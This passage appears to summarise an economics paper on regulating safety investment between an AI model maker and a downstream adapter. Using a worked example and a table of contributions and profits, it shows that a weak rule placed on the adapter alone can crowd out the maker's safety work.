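Without a rule, the maker and the adapter each contribute 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Now suppose a rule requires the adapter, but not the maker, to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The maker knows that the adapter will have to make up any shortfall. If the maker contributes nothing, its net gain from safety is 0.2, compared with 0.1875 before. So it stops investing, the adapter does the minimum, and safety falls to 0.4.

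The paper's formulas give these results for different rules, with profits that include earnings from performance:

| Rule | Maker's contribution | Adapter's contribution | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Adapter must reach 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
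| Maker must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A strict rule on the adapter alone improves safety but leaves the adapter with almost no profit. An even stricter rule would require the maker to invest more to keep the adapter from giving up.

Suitable rules on both companies double the product's safety and raise each company's profit. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. The adapter couldn't credibly promise to do more, because it moves last and would profit from breaking the promise.

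Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the adapter will backfire whenever costs follow this kind of quadratic formula and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue doesn't prevent this. A rule on the maker alone never backfires in their model.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't because the harm falls on strangers, then without a rule the companies may invest nothing in safety, so even a weak rule can't make things worse. The main analysis also includes only one adapter, and competition between several could change the result.

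This is crowding out rather than risk compensation. The maker leaves the safety work to a company that is legally required to do it. The product's performance is the same in every row of the table, and nobody uses it more boldly or feels safer. A minimum standard for the maker would bring that work back, but a cap on use would not.
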